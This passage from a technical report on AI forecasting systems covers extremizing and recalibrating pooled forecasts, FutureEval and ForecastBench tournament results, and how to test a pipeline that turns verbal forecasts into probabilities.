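For the driving bill, the mean of 0.62 has log-odds of 0.49. Multiplying by 1.73 gives 0.85, which is a probability of 0.70. If the bill passes, the Brier score improves from 0.144 to 0.090. If it fails, the score worsens from 0.384 to 0.490.

Extremizing from 0.62 to 0.70 helps only if the true chance is above 0.66, the halfway point, because the forecast closer to the true chance has the lower expected Brier score. Extremizing would lower the expected score by 0.014 if the true chance were 0.75, and raise it by 0.018 if the true chance were 0.55.

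| Pooled forecast | After √3 | Extremizing helps if the true chance is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.994 | 0.97 |

The correction hardly moves forecasts near 0.5, and forecasts near 1 have little room to improve. So Alur and colleagues found the largest improvements among forecasts between 0.6 and 0.8, followed by those between 0.2 and 0.4. They also warn that the correction worsens forecasts that start on the wrong side of 0.5.

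### Three tests with different results

The best result for extremizing comes from the AIA Forecaster. Alur and colleagues compared several corrections of its ten agents' forecasts on the 498 ForecastBench questions they had used to test pooling. They either applied a fixed factor of √3 or fitted a correction to the other questions in the same set or to an older set. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, and linear regression fits a straight line.

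| Brier score after correction | Fixed √3 | Fitted to the same set | Fitted to an older set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling of the mean | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremized log-odds average | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

The mean scored 0.1140 without correction. Platt scaling with √3 improved this by 0.0064, to 0.1076, a larger gain than the 0.0042 Alur and colleagues got by averaging ten forecasts instead of using one. Their complete system, which includes the supervisor, also scored 0.1076. If the table describes the plain mean, as they write, the supervisor's advantage disappeared after the correction.

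The best factor for the system, chosen with the outcomes known, was 2.27. Correction also improved the superforecasters' forecasts, for which the best factor was 1.72. Comparing a corrected AI system with uncorrected human forecasts is therefore unfair to the humans, as Alur and colleagues acknowledge. Their system stayed ahead even when the superforecasters' forecasts were corrected with their best factor.

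Some of the same researchers later found the opposite. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave GPT-5.1 a search tool and tested it on 1,587 ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Platt scaling with √3 raised the Brier score by 1.7%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They did not test whether this increase could be due to chance.

The correction also made the forecasts less consistent with one another. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but their sum's average squared deviation from 1 rose by 61%. If a model gives both 0.60, for example, the sum is 1.20, and extremizing raises it to 1.34.

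Moving the forecasts in the other direction helped slightly. Pulling each forecast towards the average of a group of related questions lowered the Brier score by 0.9%, and scaling all forecasts down towards zero lowered it by 1.2%. Both gains were much smaller than the 6.6% from averaging ten runs. On these questions, a small model that Yuan, Alur and colleagues trained to revise the forecasts improved the score by 2.7% with only the questions and the numbers as input, and by 9.3% with the reasoning as well.

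In Murphy's preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, Platt scaling raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the agent saw market prices and by 1.48 points when it did not. When the index is near 70, one point corresponds to a change of about 0.006 in Brier score. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Murphy found no gain distinguishable from noise. The gains for Kimi may be overstated, because the data used for fitting could still include forecasts of the same question for other dates.

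### Why the results differ

The two studies that used √3 corrected different kinds of forecast. Alur and colleagues corrected a mean of ten runs. Yuan, Alur and colleagues describe their input as an ensemble mean, but 0.1517 is their score for a single run, and the mean of ten scored 0.1417. The difference matters because averaging is one cause of excessive caution. A mean of several runs has, on average, the same covariance with the outcome as a single run but a smaller variance, so the best slope for the mean is larger.

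This probably explains only part of the gap. Suppose the variance of GPT-5.1's single-run forecasts was 0.08 (a standard deviation of 28 points). Averaging improved the score by 0.010, so the variance of the mean would be about 0.07 and its best slope about 14% larger. That could raise a best slope from 0.9 to 1.0, but not to 2.27. Testing √3 on the ten-run mean would have been more informative, but the paper does not report such a test.

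Newer models may also hedge less. The AIA system used o3, which is older than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Kimi K2.5 is also newer than o3, and its forecasts still benefited from extremizing. The prompt probably doesn't explain the difference, because GPT-5.1's prompt warned that the scoring penalizes overconfidence, which should make a model hedge more and make extremizing more useful.

Repeated runs of one model share much of their evidence, so the best extremizing factor should be near 1. A best factor of 2.27 is hard to explain by pooled information alone. It suggests that o3's individual forecasts were too close to 50%, or that something about that set of questions favored more extreme forecasts.

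Extremizing by the same factor can help or hurt a system, depending on its mix of questions. ForecastBench includes questions on whether a stock price will rise, which is close to a coin toss, and whether a swimming world record will still stand, which it nearly always does. In Murphy's data, 58% of the stock questions and 99% of the swimming questions resolved yes. If a stock has a 50% chance of rising and a model's forecast is 0.60, multiplying the log odds by √3 moves the forecast to 0.67 and worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.019. If a record has a 99% chance of surviving and the forecast is 0.90, the same correction moves it to 0.98 and improves the expected score by 0.008.

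Murphy also found that the agent was overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Murphy's hierarchical version of Platt scaling, which adds a separate constant for each source, raised Kimi's gains to 0.98 and 1.80 points. But a constant can only move all of a source's forecasts up or down, so correcting overconfidence on one source and underconfidence on another would take a separate slope for each.

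No study has varied the model, the number of runs and the question mix one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. The evidence does show that √3 is not a safe default.

### Hedged forecasts and overconfident answers

A language model can be overconfident in its answers and still make forecasts that are too cautious. For example, it may give too high a probability that it has someone's birth year right, but a probability too close to 50% that a bill will pass. Models' reputation for overconfidence seems to conflict with the claim that their forecasts are too cautious, partly because much of the evidence for overconfidence concerns answer confidence rather than forecasts.

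Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that always says 75% is overconfident on questions where it is right 60% of the time and underconfident where it is right 90% of the time. It will therefore look overconfident on a test of hard trivia and underconfident on forecasts about long-standing records.

Making forecasts more or less extreme can't correct every error. If a model gives 0.65 to events that happen 40% of the time, its forecast is on the wrong side of 0.5, and multiplying the log odds by √3 would move it to 0.74. Only adding a negative constant to the log odds, which lowers all the forecasts, can help. Such errors are common when most questions resolve no, as they did in the study by Dai and colleagues, where Platt scaling fitted to past outcomes improved Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts.

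Alur and colleagues suspect that models learn to hedge from training on human feedback, and they give two examples from o3's reasoning. In the first, the model forecast whether a corporate bond index would rise over a month. It started from a historical rate of about 61%, considered the risks and answered 60%. The index did rise, but 60% is a sensible forecast for something that happens 61% of the time. In the second, the model put the chance that a swimming record would survive a month at 98%, then cut it to 97% to allow for unknown risks. This looks more like hedging, because the weekly rate it had calculated implied more than 99%. But the month included the Paris Olympics, when records are most at risk. The improvement from extremizing across hundreds of questions is better evidence of hedging than either example.

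### Correcting the same error twice

A fitted word-to-number table already corrects a model's underconfidence. For example, it might raise "likely" from the human value of 0.70 to 0.78 because 78% of the events the model calls "likely" happen. Extremizing the combined forecast by √3 afterwards can correct the same underconfidence again.

| Treatment of "likely" | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|
| Human value | 0.70 |
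| Human value, then √3 | 0.81 |
| Fitted value | 0.78 |
| Fitted value, then √3 | 0.90 |

Either correction alone gives a forecast close to 0.78. Applying both overshoots by 12 percentage points, which adds 0.014 to the expected Brier score, more than twice the reduction the AIA system got from its correction.

Extremizing may still be needed with the fitted table. Ranjan and Gneiting's result applies to forecasts that are already calibrated, so a pool of fitted values can still be too cautious if the forecasters know different things. The developer should fit the factor to pooled forecasts made with the table, and expect a smaller factor than before. The table and the factor should be fitted on different questions, because the table's probabilities will look better calibrated on the questions used to fit it than they will be in use.

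Other steps can cause the same problem. Learned log-odds weights may already include an extremizing factor, and a calibrator that reads the question may already have made the forecast more extreme.

### Choosing the factor

The evidence supports starting with a factor of 1, which leaves the pool unchanged, and moving away from it only as outcomes accumulate.

1. Fix every earlier step, including the model, the prompt, the number of runs, the word-to-number table and the pooling formula. A factor fitted to single runs may be wrong for their mean.
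2. Collect resolved questions like those the system will face, with the pooled forecast it made for each. Questions about the same event count as roughly one.
3. Try factors from about 0.5 to 2.5 and find the one with the best score. Cross-validation, which scores each group of questions with a factor fitted to the others, shows whether the gain is real.
4. Pull the fitted factor towards 1 when there are few questions. With n questions and a weight of 50, the factor to use is 1 + (fitted factor − 1) × n/(n + 50).
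5. Add a constant only if the system will face a similar share of yes outcomes. A constant fitted where 83% of questions resolve no would be wrong where half do.
6. Test the corrected forecasts on later questions against the uncorrected ones, question by question. If they are not better, keep the factor at 1.
7. Repeat the process when any of the earlier steps changes.

Fitting a factor precisely can take hundreds of questions. If all the pooled forecasts were 0.2 or 0.8 and perfectly calibrated, the fitted factor would have a standard error of 0.18 after 100 questions and 0.09 after 400. A hundred questions are therefore enough to distinguish a factor of 1.7 from 1, but not a factor of 1.2. More flexible corrections need more data, which may be why isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling in both tests where Alur and colleagues fitted the two methods.

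The search should include factors below 1, because the forecasts may be too bold. If events with a pooled forecast of 0.90 happen 80% of the time, the correct factor is 1.39/2.20 = 0.63. If events with a pooled forecast of 0.80 happen 90% of the time, the correct factor is 2.20/1.39 = 1.58. A factor below 1 is most likely for single runs, for questions that are close to coin tosses, and for systems that add up evidence as if it were independent. When Murphy added up the evidence from successive searches, the best multiplier for the sum was never above 0.35, possibly because the searches kept finding the same facts.

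Murphy also tested a factor that falls as the runs disagree more:

factor = the larger of f and 1 − c × s

Here s is the standard deviation of the runs' log-odds, c sets how quickly the factor falls and f is its floor. For the five driving reports s is 1.29, so with c = 0.2 and f = 0.5 the factor would be 0.74, and the probability from averaging log-odds would fall from 0.64 to 0.61. A factor of 1, which leaves the forecast unchanged, worked best in cross-validation on ForecastBench, although the idea of shrinking is sensible.

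If a factor of 1.5 had been fitted to 100 past outcomes, pulling it towards 1 would reduce it to 1.33 and move the driving forecast from 0.62 to 0.66. The five models have no record of past forecasts to fit a factor to, and they may have read the same articles, so the forecast stays at 0.62.

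## What tournaments show and how to test a pipeline

The outcome of the driving bill alone can't show whether 62% was a good forecast. Forecasting tournaments give AI systems hundreds of questions and compare their results with people's forecasts. The two main ones are FutureEval, a series of contests on Metaculus, and ForecastBench, the benchmark that Murphy and Alur and colleagues used. Both accept only numbers, so they test every part of a forecasting system except the conversion from words.

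### FutureEval's questions and scores

FutureEval consists of a leaderboard of models that all answer the same prompt, contests between developers' own bots, and human forecasts for comparison, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026). A bot is a program that researches a question with one or more language models and submits a forecast without human help. The main contest runs three times a year.

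Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* covers the spring 2026 contest, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. Of these questions, 56% were yes/no, 31% asked for a quantity and 13% were multiple-choice. The organizers opened a question every two hours and closed it 90 minutes later. Metaculus chose ten professional forecasters for their records on the site, and they answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. The bots forecast in the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' numbers.

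Metaculus compares the two sides as teams. The bot team is the ten bots with the best scores on the questions that the professionals did not answer, so a bot can't get in by being lucky on the shared ones. For a yes/no question, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts, and the score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave the driving bill 62% and the professionals gave it 70%, the bots would score −12 if it passed and 100 × ln(0.38/0.30) = +24 if it failed.

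The table gives the bot team's average in each season that had a professional team. The summer 2026 scores come from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and the interval for that season was calculated from the p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
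| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcomes about 18% less probability than the professionals did, as a geometric average. A score of −0.26 means they gave 0.3% less. After four seasons with no clear trend, the bots almost closed the gap within a year.

If the teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in 93.5% of such contests (p = 0.935). They may still differ, since the interval allows a lead of about six points for either team. The change from spring to summer is also well within what chance could produce (p = 0.784).

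In spring, the bot team nearly tied the professionals overall, leading by 3.47 on numeric questions but trailing by 2.51 on the 63 yes/no questions. Metaculus warns against reading much into such small groups of questions. Individual bots did worse than the bot team. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer.

### Ten good bots or all of them

In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals. According to Metaculus, teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and a team of four scored highest, though the differences among these sizes were mostly noise. Performance fell as teams grew beyond ten bots and levelled off at around 50 bots.

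In the summer results, the top ten bots scored −0.26, while the team of all 274 scored −12.08, giving the actual outcomes about 11% less probability than the professionals did. The median of 274 forecasts reflects the typical bot, which is much weaker than the best ones.

A developer can copy the selection method as well as the team size. In spring, Metaculus picked the ten bots by their results on 198 scored questions, a much longer record than most new systems have. Until a developer has a comparable record, using a few strong models from different companies is better than using every available model.

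The model's reasoning effort matters too. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models with the same prompt at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight did better at higher effort. GPT-5.1's average score against the other bots rose from 4.56 to 11.32.

### What the bot makers reported

After the spring contest, Metaculus asked the bot makers how their systems worked and compared the answers with the bots' scores. Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* tested 33 features on up to 42 bots that had each forecast at least 100 questions. The q-value in the table is the p-value corrected for the number of tests.

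| Feature of the bot | Correlation with score | p | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 makes the final forecast | +0.42 | 0.007 | 0.238 |
| Extremizes | −0.30 | 0.055 | 0.365 |
| Aggregates several forecasts | −0.19 | 0.236 | 0.557 |
| Uses several models | −0.10 | 0.535 | 0.736 |
| Caps its forecasts | −0.03 | 0.853 | 0.958 |

Bots that extremized or aggregated their forecasts tended to score lower, but no feature in the survey was significantly related to score. Four of the 33 tests had p-values below 0.05, when one or two would be expected by chance alone.

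The negative correlation for aggregating is probably weak evidence that aggregating hurts. Teams of bots beat the best single bot on the same questions, which is a far more direct test. Most serious bots may also aggregate already. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 of its analyses, reports that 86% of the winners in fall 2025 did. If the share was similar in spring, the correlation depends on a handful of bots that submitted a single forecast, and one or two good bots among them could produce it.

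The correlation between extremizing and lower scores could mean that extremizing hurts, since FutureEval's logarithmic scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily. Extremizing a forecast of 0.95 by √3 moves it to 0.994, which gains 4.5 points if the event happens and loses 211 if it doesn't. This raises the expected score only if the event has more than a 97.9% chance. But makers of weaker bots may also be more likely to try extremizing, and some may have chosen a poor factor. The analysis included only 48 of the 180 bots' makers, and 62% of them had won prizes, compared with 28% of all participating makers.

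Such correlations are unstable. Capping had a correlation of +0.48 with the score among the fall 2025 winners (p = 0.005), but −0.03 in spring across winners and non-winners.

Metaculus also tested recalibration by applying Platt scaling to bots' forecasts from two earlier seasons. The Brier score on yes/no questions improved by 0.016, with a p-value of about 0.0005. This supports fitting a correction to past outcomes, but the correction may not have made the forecasts more extreme.

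### ForecastBench and the parity result

ForecastBench uses only yes/no questions. Half of each round's 500 come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half from databases, with questions such as whether a stock price or an economic statistic will rise. Systems submit forecasts before the outcomes are known and join the main leaderboard after 50 days.

In July 2026, the benchmark's organizers, the Forecasting Research Institute, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. They ranked a system from the company Cassi AI first. A one-sided test of whether Cassi's system was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, and the p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.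 Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

The organizers noted that they had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. They also noted that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the evidence fits parity better than an AI lead because the confidence intervals overlap so much.

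Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark does not measure superforecasters at their best. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a commercial interest in the answer, points out that they worked largely alone in 2024 and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the benchmark compares one AI with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members. Both are right about the design. The 2024 figure comes from a crowd that did not confer, which is harder to beat than a typical superforecaster but easier to beat than a superforecasting team.

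The organizers planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. No results from it seem to be public as of early December.

Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on ordinary questions. Their skill at conditional forecasts is less settled. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Anyone building a pipeline that stores statements such as "if Congress attaches the bill, it will probably become law" should therefore test them separately.

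### When the market price is in the prompt

ForecastBench's organizers show forecasters the market price for each market question. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts, which suggests that it mostly copied them. The superforecasters saw the prices too, so the prices did not give AI a special advantage. Still, a forecaster can score well on these questions by copying the market price.

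Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 forecasts from the benchmark's public data, worked out what copying would earn. On market questions, the leaderboard scores each forecast p against the market price m on the day the forecast was due:

adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²

Submitting m scores zero, and negative scores are better. The price in the prompt is ten days older than m and slightly less accurate, so copying it scores a little worse. On the Brier Index, where higher is better, copying the prompt price would score 70.9, while the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6 in August.

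Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, with adjusted scores of −0.022 and −0.017 and uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two can be judged without the correction because others had singled them out before the analysis. That is fair for the superforecasters, but the organizers had picked out Cassi's system because it topped their leaderboard, so its score may partly reflect luck.

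The superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 resolved market questions, and its 95% interval, from −0.035 to −0.002, is much wider than the 0.005 gap between them and Cassi's system. This small sample is a bigger obstacle to ranking the two than the age of the human forecasts.

Even the published index is a poor way to follow progress. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The index adds back the market's average Brier score over all the questions, and that average rose as harder questions resolved. Anyone comparing two systems should use the same questions, or at least scores from the same date.

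Seeing the market price also helps weaker systems a great deal. ForecastBench's own baseline models had a median score of 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50%. A developer who tests a pipeline on market questions should therefore record whether each model had the price, and score the price itself as a competing forecast.

### Words against numbers on the same questions

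No contest or published study seems to have compared language models' scores when they forecast the same future events in words and in numbers. FutureEval's own bots must end their answers with a percentage. Friedman and colleagues rounded numbers that people had already given, and the studies of fitted phrases mostly scored answers to factual questions. A developer who relies on verbal forecasts has to run that comparison themselves.

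The cleanest test does the research on each question once and saves it. Two separate calls then give the same model the saved research, one asking for the probability of yes and the other for a prose report with no numbers. The calls must be separate because a model that has just written "32%" will pick a phrase to match. The report then goes through the pipeline exactly as it would in use, and the test compares the accuracy of the resulting probability with that of the percentage. If the pipeline pools five reports, the comparison should pool five percentages too.

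The same test should include two simple competitors, the market price (where there is one) and a constant forecast equal to the share of past questions that resolved yes. In *I Ran Five Diverse AI Agents Against Five Clones for 14 Nights* (Jozefiak, 2026), five agents with different roles competed against five copies of one agent. The diverse team led on the first scoreboard, with a Brier score of 0.0225 against 0.0275, but after 4,130 forecasts a constant forecast had tied both teams. Without the constant forecast, the comparison would have looked like a success for diversity.

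The word-to-number table can be fitted on the oldest questions and the extremizing factor on later ones, with the newest kept for testing the result. Questions about the same event should stay in the same group. If "Will the bill pass by January?" is used to fit the table and "Will the bill pass by March?" to test it, the test partly reuses the data the table was fitted to.

### Keeping the outcomes out

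The easiest way to avoid leaked outcomes is to forecast events that haven't happened yet, as both tournaments do. Testing on past questions is faster but riskier, because a model may have learned the outcome in training or may find it in a search. Asking the model to pretend it doesn't know the outcome is not enough. Metaculus' synthesis cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers tried this.

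If only past questions are available, they should have resolved after the training data of every model in the pipeline ended. This includes the reader model, because if it knows that a bill failed, it may give "likely" a lower number and make the conversion look better than it is. Searches should cover only an archive that ends on the forecast date. Filtering by publication date can fail because pages change after publication and search engines sometimes get dates wrong.

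Leaks would also bias the comparison in favour of numbers. A model with leaked evidence that an event happened can forecast 99%, for a Brier score of 0.0001. Its strongest phrase would probably be "almost certain", which becomes 0.95 in a table of human readings and scores 0.0025. On questions without leaks, forecasts of 99% would be rarer and sometimes wrong. A developer can look for leaks by reading the reports behind the most extreme correct forecasts.

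### Scoring the difference question by question

Some questions are much harder than others, which adds noise to any average. Scoring both versions on the same questions and taking the difference removes much of it. If q is the forecast from words and p the stated percentage, the paired difference on one question is

d = (q − y)² − (p − y)² = (q − p)(q + p − 2y)

and a negative value favours the words. Suppose one model calls the driving bill "unlikely", which the table converts to 0.20, and states 32% in the other call. If the bill fails, d is 0.040 − 0.102 = −0.062. If it passes, d is 0.640 − 0.462 = +0.178.

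The average of d over n questions estimates how much the words raise or lower accuracy, and its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of d. For two forecasts 10 points apart around 50%, such as 0.45 and 0.55, d is either +0.10 or −0.10. So s would be about 0.10 if the two versions typically differed by 10 points on uncertain questions.

To detect an average difference δ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of questions must be about

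n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

With s = 0.10 and δ = 0.005, the test needs 7.85 × 400, or about 3,100, questions. Power of 80% means the test would detect a true difference of 0.005 four times out of five.

| Standard deviation of the paired differences | Questions to detect 0.005 | To detect 0.01 | To detect 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 785 | 196 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3,140 | 785 | 196 |
| 0.20 | 12,560 | 3,140 | 785 |

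A difference of 0.005 matters, since it is close to the 0.006 that separated GPT-5 from GPT-5 Mini in the results of Bosse and colleagues. But the spring FutureEval contest had only about 166 yes/no questions, enough to detect a difference of about 0.022 at this standard deviation. Collecting the 3,140 questions needed to detect 0.005 would take 19 seasons of that size, or more than six years. ForecastBench supplies that many in seven rounds, though many of its questions are related.

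Related questions each add less information than independent ones, as correlated forecasters do in a pool. If questions come in groups of five on the same event and their paired differences have a correlation of 0.2, each question is worth 1/(1 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.56 of an independent one. The number of questions needed then rises from 3,140 to about 5,650. A developer can account for this by averaging d within each event and treating the events as the sample.

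Most developers want to know whether words score too much worse than numbers, not whether they score better. They can decide in advance on the largest acceptable loss, say 0.005, and check whether the upper end of the 95% interval for the average of d is below it. If words score as well as numbers, a test with 3,140 questions has an 80% chance of passing this check. Finding no significant difference in a smaller test would not show that words are as good, just as the summer score doesn't prove that the bots equal the professionals.

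When there aren't enough outcomes, a later market price can replace y in the formula for d. This removes most of the luck in a single outcome. For example, if the market gives the driving bill a 25% chance a month later, the squared gap is 0.0025 for the 0.20 derived from words and 0.0049 for the stated 0.32. This method can mislead if the market is wrong, or if both versions saw an earlier price and one stayed closer to it. It is useful for choosing between early designs, but the final test should use outcomes.

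### Checking the phrases and the reader

An overall score can hide a phrase whose probability in the table is wrong. The test should therefore list how often the model used each phrase and how many of those events happened. In the invented record, 33 of 40 "likely" events happened, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.68 to 0.91. That interval includes both the human value of 0.70 and the fitted value of 0.78. Estimating a true share of 0.78 to within 5 percentage points takes about 260 uses of the phrase. Rare phrases will never get that many, so it is more practical to check whether the shares rise in the expected order and to merge neighbouring phrases if they don't.

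The reader model needs a separate check against a person's reading of a few hundred reports, because even rare reversals of yes and no can noticeably worsen the Brier score. If an event has a 90% chance and the program records 10%, the expected score rises by (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64. One such error in a hundred reports adds 0.0064 to the average, more than the 0.005 difference the test is meant to detect. Finding no reversals in a sample of 300 reports still leaves a true rate of up to about 1% plausible, so strong phrases such as "highly likely" and "almost certain", where a reversal adds the most error, need a larger sample than the rest.
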